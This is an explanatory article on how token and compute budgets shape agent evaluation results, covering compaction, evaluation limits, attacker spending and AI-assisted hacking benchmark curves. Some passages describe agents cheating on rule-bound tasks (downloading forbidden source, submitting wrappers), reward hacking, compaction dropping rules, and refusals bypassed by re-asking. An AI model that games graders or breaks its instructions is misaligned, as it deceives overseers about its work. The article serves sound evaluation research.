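# How inference budget shapes measured autonomy and misbehaviour in agentic tasks

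## What an inference budget is and what agent tests measure

An inference budget is the most computation that an AI system may use on a task during a test. Inference means running a finished model, as distinct from training it. The budget is usually measured in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads or writes and that its provider bills for. It matters most in tests of agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps by calling tools (a command line, a file editor, a web browser) and reading the results. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent can keep working for minutes or days, so someone has to decide when to stop it.

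Companies and governments test agents to find out how much work a model can do on its own and whether it follows its instructions along the way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on the most advanced models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that the cap on computation is a design choice that greatly affects the result.

### One run, call by call

A run (or trajectory) is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the stop. It needs a model, tools and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool requests and decides when the run ends. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a bug in a Python library for astronomers. The scaffold first called the model with the bug report, and the model wrote a plan. On the tenth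 call, the model requested a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug. The scaffold carried out both requests, added the results to the conversation and called the model again. The model ran the tests on the 23rd call, then wrote a summary and finished on the 31st.

The model retains no information between these calls. As Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, the scaffold sends the whole conversation so far, called the context, as input to every call. The model therefore processes the plan from the first call again on every later call.

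As an invented example, suppose the opening instructions take 5,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000 more, of which the model writes 200 and the tools return 800. Call number k reads the whole conversation so far, which is 5,000 + 1,000(k − 1) tokens, so n calls read 5,000n + 500n(n − 1) tokens in total. After 100 calls, the conversation is about 105,000 tokens long and the model has written 20,000 tokens, but it has read 5.45 million. After 200 calls, it has read 20.9 million, nearly four times as many tokens for twice as many calls.

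*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes the same quadratic growth in real agent applications. The invented totals are also about the right size. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 calls per problem on a set of software repair tasks.

Providers reduce the bill by caching, which means storing the results of processing text and charging much less when the same text is sent again. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a million tokens cost $0.11 to re-read from the cache, $2.75 to add to it and $11 to write as output. At those rates, the invented 100-call run would cost about $1.09, against roughly $12 with no cache, and re-reading would still make up a little over half the bill. In the agent records that Park and colleagues analysed, that share rose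 with the length of the context, to as much as 73%. Much of the re-reading is useless, since the agents in their benchmark runs later referred to only 27% of the text that tools returned.

Token use also varies a lot between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 tasks. For the same model and task, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. A token cap that lets one attempt finish can therefore easily cut off another attempt at the same task.

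### When the context window fills

Every model has a context window, which is the most text it can take in on a single call. The window is about a million tokens for leading models in late 2026, and 200,000 or 400,000 for many earlier ones. A long run will exceed this limit, so the scaffold usually shortens the older part of the conversation, which is called compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the standard sequence, in which the agent pauses, a model writes a summary of the work so far, the summary replaces the original context, and the agent resumes.

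Scaffolds differ in when they compact the context and what they keep. AISI maintains Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework that by default compacts the context when the window is 90% full, according to its documentation page *Compaction*. An evaluator can choose to have earlier messages summarised, old tool results deleted, or the oldest messages removed. The summary method keeps the system message and the original task input, and summarises only what came after.

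*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a different scaffold, OpenCode, in which the summary replaces the task prompt as well. In one test, ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new version from the old one or wrapping it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

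The loss had little effect on task scores. For the two models with million-token windows whose contexts filled often enough to tell, scores stayed about the same whether compaction came early or late, because the agent could re-read its own files from disk and continue working. It could not recover the rules this way, because no file contained them. Cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain how it started. Raising the token budget usually leads to more compactions as well as more steps, and in some scaffolds this means the agent works late in the run without the rules it began with.

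*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) distinguishes peak context, the largest input to any one call, from cumulative consumption, the sum over all calls. A compaction trigger limits only peak context, so cumulative consumption can keep growing for as long as the run lasts.

### The limits an evaluator can set

AISI's *Setting Limits* documents the caps available in Inspect, and most other frameworks offer some of them. The table applies several of these caps to the invented run, assuming the agent submits a single, correct answer on its 100th call, after 20 minutes.

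| Limit | What it counts | Cap | The run needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens per run | Everything read and written, re-reading included | 5 million | 5.47 million | Fail |
| Output tokens per run | Only what the model writes | 500,000 | 20,000 | Pass |
| Reasoning tokens per call | Working-out before a single reply | 16,000 | Under 200 | Pass |
| Turns | Calls to the model | 50 | 100 | Fail |
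| Wall-clock time | Minutes from start to stop | 15 | 20 | Fail |
| Money | The bill at current prices | $2 | $1.09 | Pass |
| Attempts | Answers the agent may submit | 1 | 1 | Pass |

The agent takes the same actions in every row. Under the 5-million-token cap, the scaffold stops it after the 96th call, four calls before it would have reached the answer. Inspect scores whatever the agent has produced by then instead of treating the stopped run as an error, and AISI notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect".

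Several of these caps come from published tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, catalogued the limits used in seven well-known benchmarks. The original paper on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, allowed 50 turns and $2 per task, so the invented run would have stayed within the $2 limit but run out of turns. A later public leaderboard for the same benchmark allowed up to 250 turns in some set-ups, where the run would have passed. Readers often cannot tell which cap applied. Of the 61 sources catalogued, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no turn limit.

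Limits that sound alike can differ in what they count. Wall-clock time includes time spent queuing for a busy provider, so the same agent may pass when demand is low and fail when it is high. Inspect offers a separate limit on working time that excludes most of the waiting. An evaluator can also weight the tokens. Counting a tenth of the input and all of the output, for example, reduces the invented run's total to 565,000. Tests usually impose several limits at once, and the one the agent reaches first decides the score. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run of their main experiment between 5 and 30 million total tokens depending on the benchmark, 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and up to 999 submissions, with compaction at 130,000 tokens.

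### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can use a fixed inference budget on one long run (serial compute) or divide it among several shorter, independent runs (parallel compute). A long run gives the agent room to explore, notice a mistake and repair it, while several short runs give it more chances of a lucky start.

Two tests with the same total token budget can measure rather different things, depending on whether the budget goes to one long run or several short ones. Because re-reading grows so quickly as a run gets longer, splitting the budget allows more calls in total but far fewer in each run. The invented run used 5.47 million tokens for 100 calls. Divided equally among ten runs, the same tokens would allow 28 calls each, or 280 in all. The split works well for a puzzle that a good first idea can solve, but not for a job that takes 100 steps in sequence, because none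 of the ten runs would get a third of the way.

### Capability, propensity and autonomy

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines the terms in nearly those words. Regulators also use the distinction. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to examine sources of risk beyond capabilities, including propensities.

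Neither can be observed directly. Jo and Wilson argue in *Position* (2025) that a benchmark score is an inference about capability and presupposes a theory of what capability is. The inference budget belongs in that theory. Before claiming that a model cannot do a task, an evaluator must make a serious effort to get the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation. The EU code requires this effort, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists adjusting test-time compute among the code's examples of elicitation methods.

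Capability and propensity also get mixed up in practice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows that systems with similar capabilities can differ predictably in task performance because their propensities differ. A model inclined to give up early will score below its ability at any budget, and raising the budget won't help much.

Agent tests are mostly tests of autonomy, which evaluators measure by the length and difficulty of the work an agent completes without human help. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Longer tasks generally take more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest ones first.

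The propensity at issue is the use of unsanctioned strategies, which are ways of pursuing the task that the agent's instructions or permissions rule out. In ProgramBench, for example, an agent told to rebuild a program without internet access might download the original source code, or it might submit a thin wrapper that passes every request to the original program and returns the answers as its own. Failed attempts also count, such as trying the download and finding the network blocked. The wrapper is also reward hacking, which means raising the score by exploiting the grader or the environment without doing the intended work.

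A larger budget can change how often misbehaviour occurs, even if the model's inclinations stay the same. An agent that makes more calls reaches more dead ends, where a forbidden shortcut looks most useful. Its context is also compacted more often, and each compaction can drop a rule it was given. In some cases a smaller budget might increase misbehaviour instead, since an agent told it has three turns left may cut corners.

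Two kinds of result are therefore hard to interpret. The first is a failure under a cap. The agent may have been unable to do the task, or it may have been nearly finished, like the invented agent at call 96. The evaluator can see from the log that a limit ended the run, but not what would have happened next. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive attempts at a task tended to involve repeatedly viewing and editing the same files, so some stopped runs were probably making no progress.

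A clean record in short tests can also be misleading. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying something forbidden on any given call, independently of the others. Twenty test runs of 50 calls each would all come out clean 37% of the time. A customer who lets the same agent work for 1,000 calls on one job would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Short tests may reveal even less if the chance isn't constant. If the agent mainly tries forbidden things after it has been stuck for a while, runs of 50 calls may never reach that point.

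## Deciding whose spending the test must stand for

An agent's failure under a 5-million-token cap is good evidence about people who would stop paying at 5 million tokens, but weak evidence about anyone who would keep going. The evaluator therefore needs to decide whose results the test should bound before estimating what that actor would spend on one task, how many attempts it would make and how many days it would wait.

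Most of evaluators' concerns involve four kinds of actor: a misuser with little money, a well-funded attacker, a company that deploys agents on valuable work, and an AI developer that runs many agents internally. The misuser and the attacker want harmful results, so the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do for them. For the company and the developer, whose agents do legitimate work, the evaluator also needs to know whether the agents start breaking rules in long or expensive runs.

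### What $10,000 buys

Prices set the lower end of the range. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through interfaces the developer controls. In one of its tests, The Last Ones, the agent must attack a simulated corporate network through a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. The table gives AISI's figure for the cost of a run of that size at advertised prices, and how many complete runs $10,000 would buy.

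| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | $85 | 117 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | 8,403 |

The Opus price works out at 85 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the token allowance that McFadyen and colleagues give as typical for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, costs about a dollar. An attacker or a customer would probably not give up on a valuable problem after spending a dollar.

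The 8,403 DeepSeek runs are not 72 times as useful as 117 Opus runs, despite their much lower price per run. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Thousands of extra runs could help a great deal if a model stalls through bad luck, but most of them will stall too if it lacks a necessary skill. AISI could not tell from the runs whether the models lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

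The cost ratio between two models differs between full-length runs and tasks that both models solve every time. AISI found that these solved tasks cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, a ratio of about 45, whereas the ratio for a full-length run is 71. For Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, the ratio was higher on solved tasks, at 2.5 ($15.17 against $6.12), than on a full-length run, at 1.8. AISI ran the open models through other companies' servers, so an actual bill might differ from these figures.

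Tests by CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, support the same caution. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark that CAISI wrote and kept out of training data. An evaluator therefore can't use price to convert one model's result into another's, and needs to test each model that the actor might plausibly use.

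Cheap open models also appeal to misusers because their use is harder to control. The developer of a closed model can monitor accounts and ban them, but nobody can do that to a downloaded copy, and its owner can often strip out its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI met only occasional refusals from V4-Pro and got past them by asking again a few times.

### What large projects have spent

Three projects from 2026 show how much inference well-resourced organisations will use when they want a result. The biggest was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved it had about 10,000 agents working at once, reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

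OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The token count is consistent with that. The model was unreleased and had no list price, but Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship of the previous summer. At that price, the output tokens alone would cost $3.9 million.

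The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI staff used the company's coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others, so this should not be counted as 10,000 separate attempts. The staff also chose the target during the work. They started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem, then moved them to Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, so more than half went on other work. An attacker willing to break into any one of 20 companies could divide money among targets in the same way, and a test with a single fixed target would miss that.

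Anthropic's biology project was smaller. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search through DNA data that Claude carried out with only high-level direction from scientists. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes project would have used 880,000 agent-hours if all 10,000 of its agents had worked from start to finish.

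The attack on HAWK is the most useful of the three for thinking about attackers, because one person ran it. HAWK was a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that a researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. A second project, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, cost about the same and took a billion output tokens.

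Money was not quite enough in the AES case. The model's first runs ended with the conclusion that there was nothing to find, and it kept drifting towards easier targets. A researcher got it going again with a few short messages insisting on a real discovery. A determined attacker would presumably do the same. An evaluator who stops the first time the agent reports that the task is impossible may leave most of the test's budget unused.

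Tokens are also only part of the cost. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*, Anthropic gave its models up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips over a 48-hour session to run separate protein design programs. That is about 260 chips running non-stop. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, it comes to about $31,000 of computing that a token cap would not count.

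### Estimates for the four actors

The figures below are rough estimates based on these prices and projects. An evaluator who knows more about a particular threat should replace them.

| Actor | Spend per task | Attempts | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource misuser | $100 | 1 long run on Opus 4.6, 2 on GLM-5.2 or 84 on V4-Pro | 7 days |
| Well-funded attacker | $100,000 | About 1,000 long runs | 90 days |
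| Company deploying agents | $200 | 1 to 3 | 2 days |
| Developer with an internal fleet | $5 million | One project with thousands of cooperating agents | 7 days |

The low-resource misuser is someone with a bank card and a home computer. A hundred dollars is a guess at what such a person would risk on something that may not work. This person loses almost nothing by waiting, so a time limit of an hour or two would be unrealistic even though the budget is small.

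The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides an official starting figure for the well-funded attacker. It describes a non-state threat comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The code uses this description in its rules on protecting model parameters from theft, not in its rules on testing, but it is a reasonable picture of a serious criminal group. If such a group spent a tenth of its money on computation, it would spend about as much on it as the HAWK project did. Some governments could spend far more.

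A company's spending depends on what the work is worth. If a task takes an employee a day, at a cost of $800, then paying $200 for an agent's attempt is attractive even if the agent fails half the time. The number of attempts per task stays low because someone has to check the results, and checking can cost more than the run. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate the AES attack and writing it up. But a company may give its agents thousands of tasks a month, so misbehaviour that occurs in only a small share of runs can still turn up regularly.

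For a developer, the timing of the spending matters as well as its size. OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes on August 28, 2026, and launched the project on September 1, while the model was still training. Partway through the project, staff switched the agents to a better-trained version. OpenAI reports that it kept up its usual monitoring and isolation throughout, but a test just before public release would have come after the model's most expensive job. To bound what an internal fleet might do, a developer has to test before the fleet starts, and probably again when the model changes.

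These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but an error of that size matters less than it sounds. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If that pattern holds at much larger budgets, a test based on half the true figure misses one such increase, while a test budgeted for the $100 misuser misses about ten of the increases available to the $100,000 attacker.

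Evaluators can easily afford the cheaper budgets. In the same work, AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests alongside AISI's, allowed 1,000 turns per run and paid from under $1 to nearly $100, depending on the task's difficulty. At the $10 average, five runs on each of the 96 tasks in AISI's full set of short hacking tests would cost about $4,800 per model. Repeating a $5 million project five times would cost $25 million for a single task, so evaluators have to estimate results at that level from smaller runs.

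### How quickly a budget goes out of date

A fixed token cap represents less money as prices fall. OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on June 26, 2026. According to Woolf's price history, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80% on July 30, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens, with the same percentage cut for input and cached text. The invented 100-call run from the previous section would have cost about 76 cents on Luna before the cut and 15 cents after it. Luna is only one model, but several public price indexes also fell sharply in the months before October. Phillips (2026) cautions in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single token price captures all activity.

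Actors care more about results than tokens, and the price of results has fallen even faster than most token prices. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives a more extreme example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a hard science exam for about $0.30 per question, and Luna later matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

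Suppose an evaluator wants a result to stay valid for t years for an actor with B dollars. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, the test needs a budget of about B × 13^t at today's prices. For the misuser with $100, that means $360 to cover six months and $1,300 to cover a year.

This may overcorrect, because Roodman's benchmarks consist of questions and games, and long agent runs may not get cheaper at the same rate. Much of the fall also comes from new models matching old ones, which doesn't lower the price of the model under test. The developer of a closed model can keep its price unchanged, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price as the model it replaced. So the 13-fold allowance is probably too generous for a claim about one closed model. It suits a broader claim, such as that nobody with $100 can carry out a certain attack using AI. But a year from now, someone with $100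 would be using a newer model, and testing that model would be better than relying on the formula.

AISI's comparison of open and closed models gives another estimate of how long a result lasts. The leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, then within about half a year other people will be able to do with a downloadable model whatever a well-funded attacker can do with a closed one today, without the safeguards and probably for less money.

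### What official texts require

The EU code comes closest to requiring this kind of reasoning. The European Commission publishes the code, and signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security requires companies that sign to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". At the least, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model.

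So a signatory has to start by choosing whose spending the test should represent, once for misuse and once for ordinary use. The code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, so its internal fleets of agents arguably count too. The elicitation rule also applies to propensities, so a company that tested capabilities with a large budget but misbehaviour only in short runs would struggle to show that it had met the standard for both.

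The code requires evaluation teams to have "adequate compute budgets" that allow for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs", parallel runs and repeat runs, but it sets no figure in tokens or euros. The same appendix does set a figure for time, giving 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. There may be a good reason to leave out a fixed token count, since it would have gone out of date within months. But without one, two companies could name the same attacker, choose budgets that differ by a factor of a thousand, and both call them adequate.

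Developers' published practices vary too. The Future of Life Institute compared how leading developers tested their models as of November 2025. Under the code's heading of adapting test-time compute, its examples include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" results in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 credits the model with a task if any of five attempts succeeds. Five attempts reasonably represent the use of a company that has to check every answer, but they are far fewer than the 84 long runs that $100 buys on V4-Pro.

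In the United States, CAISI chose an American reference model for its cost comparison with DeepSeek V4 by ruling out any that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This is a sensible way to keep weak or expensive models out of the comparison, but it doesn't determine how many tokens an agent should get. AISI asks evaluators only to state the token, turn, cost and time limits they used.

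### Whether very large budgets are worth testing

Very few organisations could run 10,000 agents for four days, and the few that could do so have other options. A group with $100,000 can hire a skilled hacker, and a government with $5 million can hire a team. An agent's expensive success may add little to what these actors can already do. A headline that a model can break into a corporate network can also mislead the public if it omits whether the run cost $85 or $5 million.

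McFadyen and colleagues reply that both ends of the range matter. Low-budget results indicate accessibility, meaning what people with few resources could do, while high-budget results indicate the ceiling, meaning what well-resourced actors could achieve. On this view, evaluators should still run the expensive test and address the headline problem by publishing the cost next to the result.

Falling prices strengthen the reply. At Roodman's rate, a result that costs $100,000 today would cost about $7,700 in a year and $590 in two. The rate may well slow, but even a much slower fall would let ordinary misusers afford some results that now require the largest budgets. The cryptography projects also suggest that money can replace some expertise. The person who ran the HAWK project was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and the messages that kept the AES project going were short, nontechnical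 and full of spelling mistakes. But the person running each project worked at Anthropic and knew how to set up agents, which a typical misuser may not know.

The ceiling deserves more weight when the developer cannot restrict the model after release. The developer of a closed model can raise the price, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, so a budget that covers the next six months may be enough if the developer tests again within that time. A developer that releases open weights can do none of these things, and copies will still be in circulation when computation is far cheaper. The evaluator should therefore test an open-weight model with the largest budget it can afford, even if nobody would spend that much on an attack today.

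## Measuring success across a range of budgets

An evaluator can measure success at many budgets with a single set of runs. The scaffold lets every run continue to the largest budget worth testing and records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. A run that first succeeded at 3 million tokens would have failed under a 2-million-token cap and passed under a 4-million-token cap, so the evaluator can calculate the success rate at every lower cap. A plot of those rates against the budget is called a capability curve, and producing it is called a budget sweep.

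### How the fullest sweep worked

McFadyen and colleagues ran the most thorough published sweep. Their main experiment tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and the hard portion of HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' checklists). They added AISI's earlier data on two hacking tests, The Last Ones (the 32-step network attack) and a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks (in which the agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text). The combined data cover twelve models, but only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have results on all seven tests.

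Token caps ranged from 5 million per run on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones, with a cap of 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks. In the main experiment, each model ran five times on every task under each of two conditions. With oracle feedback, the scaffold reported whether each submitted answer was correct, and the run ended after the first correct answer. Without feedback, the agent received only a message that its answer had been saved. The hacking tests used only oracle feedback, also with five runs per task.

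To draw the curve, the researchers score run i as zero until κ_i, the token count at which it first reached its best result s_i, and credit it with s_i from then on:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

On most of the benchmarks, s_i is 1 if run i ever submits a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The height of the curve at budget t is the average of S_i(t) over all the runs. If four of five runs succeed, at 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 8 million tokens, the curve is at 40% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 60% for 5 million and 80% for 10 million.

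An evaluator also wants to know whether the curve is still rising where it ends. If y is the height of the curve in percentage points, the growth rate at the cap is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain over the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count anything under 1 point per tenfold increase as weak growth, effectively a plateau.

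That threshold is strict. It corresponds to 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, so a handful of runs can decide the outcome. The FrontierMath set has only 12 tasks, which gives 60 runs for each model under each condition. A single success in the second half of the budget then produces a growth rate of 5.5 points per tenfold increase in budget. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two late successes out of 500 runs are enough to exceed the threshold. The paper presents the threshold as a descriptive convention, and "still growing" is best read as "at least one or two runs succeeded late".

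Calculating scores at lower budgets from the same runs removes a lot of noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Separate tests at 15 and 30 million tokens could easily differ by that much by chance. On a cumulative curve, the difference comes only from runs that succeeded between those two budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares hacking agents with defensive ones, recommends this method for the same reason.

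Scoring a long run as if it had stopped early can understate what the agent would achieve on a small budget, and so exaggerate the benefit of a large one. An agent that expects a long run may explore widely before it submits anything. If it had known it had only a million tokens, it might have submitted sooner and sometimes been right.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares scores at the top of each benchmark's usual budget with scores at the cap. The gains are McFadyen and colleagues' averages across models and both conditions. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, because the increases vary widely.

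| Benchmark | Top of usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the sweep (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

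The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench is small, but the cap there was only 1.4 times the top of the usual budget. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores were rising almost as fast as on FrontierMath. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a small difference to a much wider range, but it is consistent with the plateau test, in which all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the budget rose more than 600-fold, and every model had levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens.

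The averages also hide large differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. The 12 problems come from the benchmark's public set, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

AISI's July 2026 summary reports larger software gains than the table above because it measures them from a smaller starting budget. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Published tests of these benchmarks limit time or turns, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated that agents reaching those limits had used 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and 473,000 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's starting budget is near the bottom of both ranges, while the table measures gains from the top. An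 evaluator who caps SWE-Bench Pro at 1 million tokens will therefore miss much of the performance that agents can reach with more tokens, but will miss almost none of it with a cap of 16 million.

AISI's summary leaves open whether the 25% is a relative increase or 25 percentage points. The six models solved about two-thirds of the tasks at full budget, so they would have started from about 53% if the increase is relative, or about 42% if it is in percentage points.

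### Hacking tests

Extra budget has made the clearest difference in cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported tests of frontier models released up to November 2025. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra budget than newer ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

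AISI acknowledges that it made too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. But McFadyen and colleagues tested a larger set of models, and their results support the main finding. All ten models that took the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Longer attacks gave a similar result. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with no observed plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the agent. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, the average number of steps completed at a fixed 10 million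 tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run reached step 22. On a second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

The 59% is probably a relative gain. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps at 100 million tokens, which is 63% more than 9.8. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. For several models, the right-hand side of that graph is based on fewer runs. For example, Sonnet 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so part of any bend at 10 million could come from the smaller sample.

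AISI found Mythos Preview still improving at 100 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues, who used a newer version of the model, count it as having levelled off. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed all 32 steps of the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which leaves it little room to improve. Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off on this test, but at a much lower level, probably because it lacked a necessary skill. A plateau alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is strong or weak.

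Returns can diminish even when performance grows steadily. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, comparing the quality of their solutions with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Solutions kept improving across the whole range, but at the largest budgets, a tenfold increase in tokens improved them less than making ten times as many independent attempts would have.

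### Reach, reliability and efficiency

When a newer model has a higher curve, it may be solving new tasks, solving the same tasks more often, or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three effects separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

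The next table gives their estimates of the difference between the oldest and newest models tested on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty. The models span about a year.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 | +15 | −33% |
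| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Newer models reached more tasks on every benchmark and were more reliable on all but one. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, both gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. However, according to AISI's July summary, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

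Newer models can complete tasks that take more tokens, so a low cap tends to hide more of what they can do. Suppose three tasks take 1 million, 8 million and 40 million tokens. An older model can do only the first, however long it works, and a newer one can do all three. Both score 33% under a 2-million-token cap, but the newer model scores 100% under a 50-million-token cap while the older one stays at 33%. A low cap would also hide success on The Last Ones, a real task that no model AISI tested completed with less than 30 million tokens.

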